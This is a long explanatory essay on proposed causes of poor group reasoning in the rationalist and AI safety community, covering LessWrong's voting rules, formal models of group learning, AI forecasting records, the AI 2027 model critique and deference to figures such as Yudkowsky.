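# Why the rationalist and AI safety community reasons badly as a group: the proposed causes and how to test them

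## The community and how it forms shared beliefs

The rationalist community is a loose network of people who want to reason more accurately and who apply much of that effort to the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). It grew up around LessWrong, a website that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. It overlaps with AI safety, a field whose researchers try to keep powerful AI systems from causing serious harm. Many members think the community reasons poorly as a group, worse than their individual talents would suggest. They disagree about why, and not everyone agrees that it reasons poorly.

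### Who belongs to it

In 2006 Yudkowsky and others began writing on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about bringing one's beliefs closer to reality despite biases such as overconfidence and wishful thinking. Yudkowsky's roughly 700 posts from those years became the Sequences, and LessWrong began as a forum for people who liked them. Newcomers still encounter them early, and LessWrong's lead moderator compares knowing their main concepts to knowing calculus at a mathematics conference in the *New User's Guide*. Sheon Han recounts in *Rat Traps* that the site's top writers had started their own blogs within a few years. The best known of these writers is Scott Alexander, who wrote Slate Star Codex and then Astral Codex Ten.

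AI was part of the project from the start. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, and set up the forum as MIRI's property, according to the LessWrong FAQ. The moderators say he created the forum partly because he thought better reasoning would help people think about AI. Lightcone Infrastructure now hosts the site. According to Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, Yudkowsky has kept his distance from it and from community-building in general, so he influences the community mostly through his writing.

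Two neighbouring groups share many of the same people. One is effective altruists, who try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as they can. That goal is all they need to have in common, but *Ingroup Deference*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that they also hold an unusual spread of beliefs, for instance about the probability that AI will kill everyone. The other group is professional AI safety researchers, who work at nonprofits like MIRI and at the companies that build the most advanced systems, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

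These circles overlap but are not one group. A safety researcher at Anthropic may never post on LessWrong, and a regular at a LessWrong meetup may have no interest in charity. Many people also identify with a group only partly. Of the 5,981 people who answered the 2024 reader survey of Astral Codex Ten, 736 identified with LessWrong outright and another 2,536 only "sort of"; for effective altruism the figures were 716 and 1,908. Claims that "the community believes X" usually describe the people who write, vote, fund and hire, which is a reason to treat them with some suspicion.

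### How a claim becomes common opinion

A shared belief usually begins as a post. Anyone may submit one, but moderators review every new user's first post and first comment before publishing them, and they hold newcomers who write about AI to an especially high standard. They favor submissions from people who know what others on the site have already argued. Moderators then sort the published posts. "Frontpage" posts are broadly relevant, not tied to the news, and written to explain rather than persuade. All other posts stay on the author's personal blog, and the default list of recent posts leaves them out.

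Readers vote on posts, and the list ranks them by a mixture of score and recency. Each week the staff also pick about three posts to "curate", which go out by email to subscribers. There were more than 30,000 subscribers in January 2025, and over half of them typically open the email. A handful of people choose these posts, about 150 a year, for a far larger audience than most posts are likely to reach.

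The claim is then repeated as other writers link to the post and borrow its vocabulary, and as people bring it up at work, at local meetups and at conferences. Han, a long-time reader who never joined the community, complains of a closed circle in which rationalist blogs cite one another and reinterpret the Sequences. This is his impression, and he offers no count of links, but the hazard is real, since someone may hear a claim from five acquaintances who all took it from one essay. Finally, the claim reaches people who can offer funding and jobs. A funder who accepts it pays for work that assumes it, and the people who do that work write the next round of posts.

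Richard Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, describes in *What just happened?* (2026) how Paul Christiano's ideas became influential in AI safety. Christiano had been active on LessWrong since 2010, and he argued in a series of public writings that AI would advance gradually rather than suddenly, and that researchers could do useful safety work on systems built with existing methods. Ngo regards these writings as the main arguments that changed the field's outlook. Christiano also went to work at OpenAI, and according to Ngo, people then took the success of his predictions as evidence for OpenAI's research directions and overall strategy, which was a separate claim. This is one participant's account, and Ngo is a critic of how things turned out who writes partly from memory.

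Some of the community's discussion happens outside the forum, so anyone who studies only its public posts will miss it. Ngo mentions, for example, a long document that Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, wrote around 2018 but never released. In it, Amodei argued that existing methods would keep improving with more computing power.

### The voting rules

Karma is the score that posts, comments and users receive from votes. The staff ask readers to upvote what they want to see more of and downvote what they want to see less of. A user's karma is the sum of the karma on their posts and comments, and users with more karma cast heavier votes. The staff say this is because people who have earned the community's respect should count for more than new sign-ups.

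Every user can cast either a normal vote or a strong one. jimrandomh lists the weights below in *Vote Strength*, a page of the site's wiki last updated in April 2024. The full scale for strong votes has sixteen steps.

| Voter's karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

A strong vote from someone with 10,000 karma therefore equals nine votes from new users. Vote strength grows much more slowly than karma, though. A strong vote is worth 6 points at 1,000 karma and 13 points at 100,000.

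Since 2022, comments have had a separate agreement vote. A reader can upvote a comment as worth reading and still mark it as wrong, and the agreement score affects neither the author's karma nor the comment's visibility. Posts, where most claims enter the discussion, have only one vote, though the moderators ask readers to base it on quality rather than agreement.

Karma also gives authors some control over criticism. Authors with more than 2,000 karma can delete comments on their own frontpage posts and ban specific users from commenting there. The threshold is 50 for personal posts. The site automatically limits how often heavily downvoted users can write.

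### Good reasoners, bad groups

Group epistemology is how a group gathers evidence, argues, settles on shared beliefs and corrects them, as distinct from how well each member reasons. Philosophers treat it as part of social epistemology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* sets out two main accounts of group belief. On the simple account, a group believes something when all or nearly all of its members do. On Margaret Gilbert's account, the members have jointly committed to act as a single believer would, whatever each of them thinks in private. LessWrong has no governing body that could commit its members to a belief, so the simple account fits it better, with "most" in place of "nearly all".

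*The Independence Thesis* (Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks, 2011) uses mathematics to examine whether a group of careful people is itself careful. It argues that rational individuals can form irrational groups and that rational groups can consist of irrational individuals.

They model a community of researchers who all face the same learning problem, written ⟨Ω, *A*, *O*, *p*⟩. Ω is the set of ways the world might be, *A* the actions open to a researcher, *O* the possible outcomes, and *p* the probability of each outcome given an action and a state of the world. In their medical example, the actions are rival treatments for a disease and the outcomes are how patients fare. Each doctor repeatedly picks a treatment and sees her own result and those of her direct neighbours in a network. A method is any rule that uses the results a researcher has seen so far to set the probability of choosing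 each action next. The problem is difficult if no treatment is certain to work or to fail and no finite run of results proves which one is best.

Suppose every doctor prescribes whichever treatment has the better record so far. This is sensible for each patient. But if the better treatment has an unlucky start and all the doctors see all the results, they may all drop it, and then nobody collects the data that would expose the mistake. A few doctors who missed the bad results, or stubbornly ignored them, could have kept prescribing the treatment and helped the group correct its mistake. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues cite earlier models by Zollman in which groups that ignore a good deal of information do better than groups that share it freely, for this sort of reason. Their own theorems compare four standards of rationality and show that some versions of the thesis are true and others false,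 depending on the standard.

A group can learn slowly even if every member reasons perfectly. *Rational Groupthink* (2014) models people who repeatedly receive noisy private clues, make a choice, and see the others' choices but not their clues. It proves that if the errors in the clues follow a bell curve, a group of any size learns more slowly in the long run than four people who tell each other their clues. Each person rightly treats the others' agreement as strong evidence, so someone whose own clues point the other way goes along with the majority, which keeps those clues hidden. The LessWrong habit of writing out one's reasons at length is a partial remedy, because readers learn the clues as well as the choice. They still learn only the choice when they see an upvote or a colleague's move to a new employer.

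So we can infer little about how well a group reasons from its members' intelligence or training. A dogmatic member also can't assume that their dogmatism helps the group. Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, urge scepticism towards analyses of real cases that claim irrational members formed a rational group.

### From private biases to social ones

In its early years the community mostly treated bad reasoning as an individual problem. The Sequences taught readers to notice their own biases, and the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit, ran workshops where people learned techniques to use by themselves. Psychology's replication crisis, in which researchers repeated well-known experiments and often failed to get the published results, then cast doubt on some of the findings behind the Sequences. It also suggested that people catch other people's errors more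 readily than their own. The community became more interested in criticism and open debate, and Lightcone, which runs a forum and a conference venue, took over much of the workshops' standing.

This shift from individuals to the community assumes that true beliefs tend to win arguments when other things are equal, which they often are not. A belief can also spread because it is easy to understand, flattering to hold, or held by someone people admire. Ngo's essay reflects the shift. He blames individual researchers for rationalising, and separately blames the community for not calling it out. He says its members were too afraid of criticising powerful people and too committed to charitable readings.

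Members and critics have proposed several causes of poor group reasoning. One is that too many people defer to the same few thinkers, adopting their beliefs without checking the reasons. Visible votes may lead later readers to copy earlier ones, so that a score reflects the first reactions more than the merits. People may also conform, changing what they say or believe to fit in with friends and colleagues, whatever the evidence. Selection could produce the same uniformity without anyone changing their mind, if the community attracts people already inclined to its conclusions and repeats the ideas that spread most easily. Money, jobs and access to power may make some conclusions more welcome, and Ngo thinks such incentives easily draw people towards whichever scenarios suit them. The questions may be so hard, and feedback so scarce, that any group would do badly on them. Finally, people may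 hunt for flaws in their opponents' arguments while repairing those in their own, until contrary evidence no longer changes their minds.

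## What poor group reasoning means and what the record shows

When people say the community reasons badly, some mean that it believes false things, and others that it is overconfident, slow to admit mistakes or hard on people who disagree. A group can have one of these failings without the others, and a cause that explains one may have nothing to do with the rest. We therefore need to settle which failings the proposed causes are supposed to explain before asking which causes matter.

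### Four standards

Accuracy is how close the group's beliefs are to the truth. Researchers often measure the accuracy of forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25.

Calibration is how well confidence matches results. If a group is well calibrated, about 70% of the events it calls 70% likely will happen. Someone who gives every toss of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads is perfectly calibrated but can't predict how any toss will land. Judging calibration takes many forecasts, preferably about unrelated things. If something happens that a group gave a 10% chance, we can't tell from that one case whether the group was overconfident or just unlucky.

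Speed of correction is how long a group keeps relying on an error that someone could have found. It includes the time until somebody points out the error and the time until the people who relied on it change their minds. The second is much harder to measure, because an author can fix a post in a day while readers keep repeating the original version for years.

The last standard is that well-founded dissent survives, meaning that people with good reasons to disagree can keep making their case and getting a hearing before anyone knows who is right. In the medical example from Mayo-Wilson and colleagues, the few doctors who stuck with the unpopular treatment collected the data that everyone else needed. Dissent is well-founded if the dissenter's reasons were good at the time, whether or not the dissenter turned out to be right. A group doesn't reason well just because it gives every crank equal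 time.

These standards can conflict. A group that quickly settles on the best-supported view will often be accurate in the short run, but it will have fewer people left to notice if that view is wrong.

### Bad luck, bad methods and the choice of comparison

A judgment can turn out well or badly by luck, so its outcome doesn't prove whether the reasoning behind it was good. Luck evens out over hundreds of judgments, but arguments about the community usually rest on a handful.

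They also tend not to say what the community's reasoning is being compared with. It could be the reasoning of academics, the general public, or superforecasters, who have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that the name originally went to the most accurate two percent in a tournament funded by a US intelligence agency. The general public is a lower standard than the other two. The community's own ideals are the highest standard, because it set out to reason better than people normally do, and by that standard even ordinary reasoning is disappointing. Two people may therefore agree on all the facts even though one thinks the community reasons badly and the other thinks it reasons better than almost anyone.

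### The forecasting record

Forecasts of AI progress give the best numbers, because several groups have answered the same questions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, ran a tournament with 80 experts, 32 of them in AI, and 89 superforecasters. The experts overlapped with the community but were not a sample of it. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, against 9% of the superforecasters, according to a passage quoted under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. A commenter there adds that 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas.

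The Forecasting Research Institute has since scored the 38 questions that have known answers. Four of them were about AI benchmarks: scores on three tests of language models, and whether an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Progress beat expectations on all four. On average, the experts had given what happened a 24.6% chance and the superforecasters 9.7%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The Olympiad result was the biggest surprise. Experts gave it 8.6%, for a Brier score of 0.84, and superforecasters gave it 2.3%, for a score of 0.95. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. But all four outcomes depended on AI models improving quickly, so they are closer to one surprise than to four independent ones.

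Over all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a simple forecast of no change. The experts' lead on AI needs careful interpretation, because AI and climate experts both expected more from new technology than superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50.

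Since June 2025, the institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), has surveyed a broader group: more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in the AI industry, as well as 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. *Introducing LEAP* reports that in the first surveys, only 23% of the experts and 6% of the public thought AI would largely master FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030. By September 2026, AI had scored 94% on FrontierMath.

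That figure comes from Todd (2026), who scored 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the public missed by the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but they had passed $100 billion by July. Academic AI researchers made some of the largest errors. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 people who had published at top conferences, the median guess for when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd himself had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Most forecasters correctly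 expected little effect on employment or economic growth by now. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist organisation that gives career advice, so he isn't a neutral judge of people who expected fast progress, though he marks down his own forecasts too.

None of these samples was drawn specifically from the community. The closest is a group of 421 people who forecast AI progress during 2025 for AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes this combination of views as fairly common in the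 AI safety community. The table gives the group's median forecasts for the end of 2025.

| Question | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
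| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

These are good forecasts of AI abilities. In August 2025, Todd answered a LEAP question on FrontierMath and predicted 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most of that panel predicted. The AI Digest group had already predicted 40% for the end of 2025, and was right. The group did worse at predicting how the world would respond. It underestimated revenue by almost half and expected three times as much public concern as there was.

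The group's median forecast was good, but its typical member may not forecast well. In the 2022 tournament, the median of everyone's answers was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, and taking the median probably helped here too. The forecasters were also volunteers, and people who enjoy scoring their own predictions may forecast better than the average LessWrong reader. Still, people with the community's typical views predicted AI progress better than most experts did, which counts against the claim that the community is generally out of touch with reality.

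It is less clear that the AI world's views stayed steady when the evidence was ambiguous. Wiblin (2026), who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes how people began to expect very powerful AI much sooner in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first models trained to reason at length. Later that year, they moved their expected dates back, even further than where they had been before the release. He asks whether research results or mood drove the change. Todd found that progress stayed on the faster trend that had begun in 2024, so the later forecasts had moved in the wrong direction. That alone doesn't make the revision unreasonable, because in 2025 nobody could be sure that the trend would last.

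This evidence concerns how fast AI improves and is little help in judging whether AI will kill everyone. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median expert put it at about 3%. Scott Alexander, who had put it at 33%, took this as a serious challenge in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. He considered whether bad incentives or the forecasters' ignorance explained the gap, decided that neither did, and lowered his estimate to 20–25%. He did not go lower because of an account by Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster worried about AI, who had met nobody in the tournament with substantial expertise in machine learning and found that many superforecasters dismissed recent progress as hype.

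Events have since supported McCluskey on the progress, but they haven't settled how large the risk is. The tournament doesn't settle it either, because the people who forecast short-run questions most accurately gave neither higher nor lower estimates of extinction risk than the others. The experts and superforecasters argued for months, with money on offer for persuading one another, and few changed their minds, so Alexander wasn't unusually stubborn.

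### Was the community early on COVID?

Defenders of the community often say it saw the danger of COVID-19 before the rest of the world did, but critics reply that LessWrong, its main forum, wasn't early. The oldest LessWrong post with a COVID tag is by a self-described prepper, who took a cautious tone and recommended vitamins. By then shops in many North American cities had already run out of face masks. The next post appeared on 5 February 2020, three days after the *New York Times* reported that many leading infectious disease experts considered a pandemic likely. The writers didn't sound really worried until the middle or end of the month. On 25 February someone asked when the Center for Applied Rationality should cancel its workshops, and the top answer simply followed the guidance of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

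A search by tag misses untagged posts and what members said on their own blogs or to their friends. Even if the critics have the dates right, the verdict depends on whom the forum is compared with. Late February was two or three weeks before most of American life shut down, so LessWrong's readers had an earlier warning than people who waited for their employers to act, but the forum was late compared with epidemiologists. Taking experts seriously before your neighbours do is a merit, though a smaller one than working out the danger independently.

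We also can't judge from COVID alone how reliable the community's alarms are in general. Someone who stocks up on food at every report of a new virus will eventually be early to a pandemic. We would need to count the false alarms too, and the people who cite COVID as a success don't provide that count.

### The timelines model behind AI 2027

In April 2025 a small group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent within about three years. Almost a million people visited its website within weeks. The group also published a quantitative model with the story. The model is a good test of how the community checks its work, because the group released the code and answered the main critic at length.

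The model estimated when a leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods extended the trend in time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take humans. The model used a success rate of 80%, started from a horizon of 15 minutes, and assigned a 45% chance to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before.

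titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, worked out what this implies. Call the first doubling time T₀ and the fraction by which each doubling time shrinks α. The time needed for *n* doublings is then

t = T₀ × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) / α

As *n* grows, (1 − α)ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so even an unlimited number of doublings takes no longer than T₀/α. With the model's central values, a first doubling time of 4.5 months and an α of 0.1, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. That limit doesn't depend on the starting horizon. When a Reddit user started the simulation from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, its most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026.

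titotal accepted that a curve can break down eventually and still be useful for a few years. The objection was that the authors had given little reason to choose this one. They had also fixed α at exactly 10%, with no uncertainty, although it was one of the most influential numbers in the model. One of their arguments for the curve even pointed the wrong way. They had noted that companies now release models sooner after training them. But if delays used to be longer, the true gap between successive models was wider than their release dates suggest, and progress was slower than it looked. The model also fitted past data badly, which the authors later traced largely to a bug in how the code calculated AI's effect on the speed of AI research.

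They conceded a good deal in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published in December 2025. They admitted "a few outright errors" and paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each under a bounty scheme. Fixing the bug alone moved the median date for a superhuman coder by about nine months. All the corrections together, including a few of the authors' own, moved it from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. (These figures are for the method based on time horizons, using the assumptions of Eli Lifland, one of the authors.)

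They kept the curve and now think it deserved more weight. They argue that an AI that beats humans at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition, and that the horizon has to grow faster than exponentially for AI to get there with a finite amount of computing. That's a reasonable case for some such curve in the long run, but it doesn't show that each doubling should take 10% less time than the last, or that the speed-up had already begun in 2025.

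By its authors' account, hundreds of people reviewed the text before publication, though some saw only parts of it. The main public correction came about two and a half months after release, from a computational physicist who claimed no expertise in AI, worked in his spare time and had at first planned to ignore the project. At least one other reader had noticed something odd, but private doubts like this can't help anyone else until someone writes them up. *The practical value of flawed models* recounts how its author tried the code and distrusted the superexponential curve enough to set its probability to about zero, but still missed how strange the curve was.

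The critique's author, titotal, got a fair hearing. Lifland checked a draft for factual errors and agreed to make several changes, and the forecasters had updated their model on 8 June, eleven days before the critique was published. Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum voted the post up to 286 points. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz thanked titotal for the substance of the critique but objected to the word "bad" in its title. Still, this dissent depended on one outsider being willing to read the code.

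The authors say that mistakes of this size are normal in a young field, and that the alternative to flawed models is intuition alone. They point to an earlier model of AI progress by Tom Davidson, where fixing an error moved the median date from about 2040 to about 2030. Such mistakes therefore don't always favour early dates. But a model can be normal for its field and still too weak for the decisions people base on it, which was titotal's main worry.

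The forecast has been fairly accurate so far. Todd reports the AI Futures Project's own estimate that AI has progressed 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. The project has since rebuilt the model and reports slightly shorter timelines in its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). The 2025 model was still flawed, because its curve would have given much the same date from almost any starting point. The scenario came fairly close partly because it was also based on other evidence, and perhaps partly by luck.

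Other forecasters also make mistakes that outsiders catch. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel what share of panellists would later say that AI progress had been "rapid", and first reported the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum, with help from titotal, pointed out the difference, and the institute corrected its report within weeks. The AI Futures Project took longer to reply in full on *AI 2027*, but it had to rethink a model rather than just reword a sentence.

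### Why a list of failures proves little

Critics of the community can cite many examples, including the early research strategy of MIRI (Yudkowsky's institute), the fraud at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, a few abusive subgroups, and the trust that many members placed in OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of these may well be serious failures of group reasoning, but the examples can't show that the community reasons worse than other groups.

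Suppose two groups each make 1,000 important judgments, and the careful group gets 50 of them badly wrong while the careless group gets 150 badly wrong. A critic who wants ten damning examples will find them in either group, so ten examples barely help us tell which group we are looking at. A random sample of 100 judgments would help much more, because we would expect about 5 failures from the careful group and 15 from the careless one.

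Hindsight makes this worse. Critics pick cases because they ended badly, and once we know the ending, the warning signs look obvious and those who ignored them look foolish. We forget the similar warnings that came to nothing. Defenders do the same with successes. The one everybody remembers is the community's early focus on AI risk, which was an impressive call. The topic dominated conversation at an effective altruism conference in the summer of 2015, before OpenAI existed, and at least one journalist who dismissed it as a distraction now says he was wrong.

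Openness also distorts the list. Critics could criticise the *AI 2027* model in detail because its authors had published the code and offered money to people who found mistakes. A company that keeps its forecasts private, or a pundit who never gives a number, leaves critics much less to check. Comparing groups by their known errors would therefore penalise the most open ones.

Choosing cases by a rule that doesn't depend on how they turned out would avoid this problem. For instance, outsiders could grade the claims in every post that LessWrong's staff curated in a given year. Forecasting surveys already come closest to this, since the organisers fix the questions before anyone knows the answers. But the surveys tend to use questions that resolve within a few years, and many of the community's most important beliefs, including those about extinction, won't resolve that soon.

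## Deference to a few respected thinkers

Everybody defers to others on most questions, adopting beliefs without checking the reasons, because nobody has time to work out for themselves which foods are safe and what tariffs do to an economy. Critics complain that members of the community defer to the same few people on the questions they care about most, often without saying so. This can make one person's opinion look like the considered judgment of hundreds of people.

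### What counts as deference

A reader who checks an argument and accepts it hasn't deferred, even if its author is famous. If the author later changed their mind, that reader would ask what was wrong with the argument, whereas one who had deferred would just drop the belief. Most real cases are mixtures, in which people find an essay plausible and give it some extra credit because of who wrote it.

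Trusting a reliable expert is deference backed by evidence. A patient usually can't check her doctor's reasoning, but she has good evidence that doctors tend to be right about broken bones. A newcomer who takes a researcher's word about what AI will do in 2040 has much less evidence, because nobody has had the chance to build a track record on such questions. Someone who only pretends to agree isn't deferring, because their belief hasn't changed.

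People can also defer while having a view of their own. A person's independent impression is what they would believe from the evidence and arguments alone, ignoring what others think. A researcher's independent impression might be that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, but she might plan for 30% because colleagues she respects say 50%. That can be sensible, because her colleagues may know things she doesn't. But if she tells people "30%" without explaining how she got it, they may take it for her independent impression and count her colleagues' opinion a second time.

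### How one opinion comes to look like many

Suppose you give a claim a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4. Ten people then tell you it is true, and you double the odds for each report. This multiplies the odds by 1,024, to 256 to 1, which is more than 99% confidence. That is correct if the ten people found out independently. But if they are all repeating one person, you have heard only one report, and the odds should be 1 to 2, or about 33%. You could hardly have known the reports shared a source if nobody told you.

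People can double count evidence even when they look at it themselves. In an example from *A potential problem with group epistemics*, Alice studies the evidence and becomes more confident that human-level AI will arrive within 20 years. Bob reads mostly the same sources and reaches a similar view. He then notices that Alice agrees with him and becomes even more confident, although her agreement gives him almost no new evidence.

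The error grows as conclusions pass along a chain of people. Suppose each person gets one new clue, sees the conclusions of everyone before them, and treats those conclusions as independent. The third person counts the first clue twice, because it shaped both earlier conclusions. The fourth person counts it four times. Simulations in the same post show that a group of ten who double count can end up confident of the wrong answer. If the early clues are misleading, the group also takes longer to recover. The first person to write about a new topic may therefore have a lasting influence, even if better evidence appears later.

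Most groups are somewhere between ten separate witnesses and ten copies of one witness. A formula gives the number of independent opinions that such a group is worth. Let *n* people each make an estimate, let *v* be the variance of their errors (roughly, their average squared size), and let ρ be the correlation between any two people's errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average of the *n* estimates then has an error variance of *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. The average of *m* fully independent estimates has an error variance of *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives

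m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.3, 100 people count as 100/30.7, or about 3.3. Recruiting more people hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, and a thousand people would still count as about 3.3. (The 0.3 is only an illustration. To measure the real figure, researchers would have to collect people's independent impressions.)

The formula gives the precision of an average, and *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) warns against using it to judge how often a majority is right. Suppose that everyone copies one person on 30% of questions and judges independently on the rest. The correlation between any two people is again 0.3. If each person is right 60% of the time, the majority of a group of about 100 will be right about 87% of the time, compared with only 65% for the majority of three independent people. The majority's accuracy therefore depends on whether members share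 a little of their thinking on every question or all of it on a few.

A high correlation doesn't prove that people are deferring. As *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) notes, people share news sources, websites and biases with those around them. Two LessWrong readers who have never heard of each other could make the same mistake because both found the same essay convincing.

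### Whom people follow on AI timelines

Forecasts of when very powerful AI will arrive, called timelines, are a natural place to look for double counting, because everyone in the field gets asked for one and few have time to work out their own. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that people were treating one another's timelines as independent when they all came from the same ten or so people, and worried that this would make everyone overconfident.

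He then helped run a survey on the question. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke and McCaffary, 2023) reports the answers of 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, who said in October 2022 whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on timelines. The two most common answers were Ajeya Cotra and the respondent's own "inside view", or independent impression, and each came up at least twice as often as any of the rest. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety, and had written an influential forecast called "biological anchors", which starts from estimates of the computing done by brains and by evolution.

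Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Holden Karnofsky (a co-founder of Open Philanthropy) and Daniel Kokotajlo (who later led the work on *AI 2027*) came next, and each was mentioned roughly twice as often as anyone further down the list. When Clarke and McCaffary gave three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, the order changed a little but the broad pattern stayed the same. Yudkowsky was well behind Cotra, so he wasn't the main person people followed on this question.

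These thinkers' views are also less independent than they look. Clarke and McCaffary group Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the biological anchors report in one cluster because their views rest on similar assumptions or arguments. Someone who defers to all three people and feels reassured that they agree may be treating their agreement as stronger evidence than it is.

The results fit the claim that a few people have a great deal of influence, but not the claim that everyone else has no views of their own. One commenter wrote that there were more "inside view" answers than expected, and more variety in the people named. However, anyone could take part, and the 91 volunteers may not resemble the rest of the forum. Respondents also had to decide for themselves how much they must check someone else's view before it counts as their own independent impression. Having an inside view is prestigious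 in these circles, so some people may have claimed one they didn't have. Some of the less popular forecasters may also follow the popular ones, in which case the survey understates how concentrated deference is.

### Yudkowsky's record

In 2022 Yudkowsky began to say publicly that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, worried that some people, especially newcomers, were frightened mainly because Yudkowsky had said it. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Garfinkel recommended reading Yudkowsky's arguments but giving his estimates no more weight than those of any other smart person who had thought about AI risk for a long time. He gave six examples of what he saw as Yudkowsky's overconfidence.

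Two were failed forecasts. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and expected it to lead to human extinction by default. In 2001 he apparently believed his own small team would build an AI that surpassed humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010".

Garfinkel also counts Yudkowsky's side of a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson as a bad prediction. Yudkowsky expected a small team with little computing power to have a key insight and write a program that could improve itself and soon take over the world. Hanson replied that Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and data, and AI has since needed enormous amounts of both. Hanson also made bad calls, such as praising Cyc, a project to give computers common sense by entering facts by hand, which now looks like a dead end.

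The remaining examples depend more on Garfinkel's own views. He thinks Yudkowsky treated the early arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive when they still had large gaps. He also thinks Yudkowsky relied too much on "coherence arguments", which use a theorem about rational choice to predict how advanced AI will behave. Yudkowsky had disowned his work from before 2003, but Garfinkel could not find him discussing what these mistakes meant for Yudkowsky's current forecasts.

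Garfinkel called the examples "cherry-picked" and said that a full review would be kinder to Yudkowsky, who was only about 20 when he made the nanotechnology forecast. Six chosen failures aren't enough to judge someone's overall accuracy, but they show that Yudkowsky had already been very confident, and wrong, about an imminent technological catastrophe. That record is relevant to anyone tempted to treat his confidence as evidence in itself.

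Richard Ngo, who later wrote *What just happened?*, downvoted the post. He argued that anyone who does pioneering work will have a mixed record, and that people with better records have often just avoided making big claims. He agreed there was a good case that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but he wanted readers to correct for that and still give great weight to Yudkowsky's general outlook, because he thought deference was most useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously. Garfinkel replied that someone can be an unusually original thinker without giving unusually accurate probabilities.

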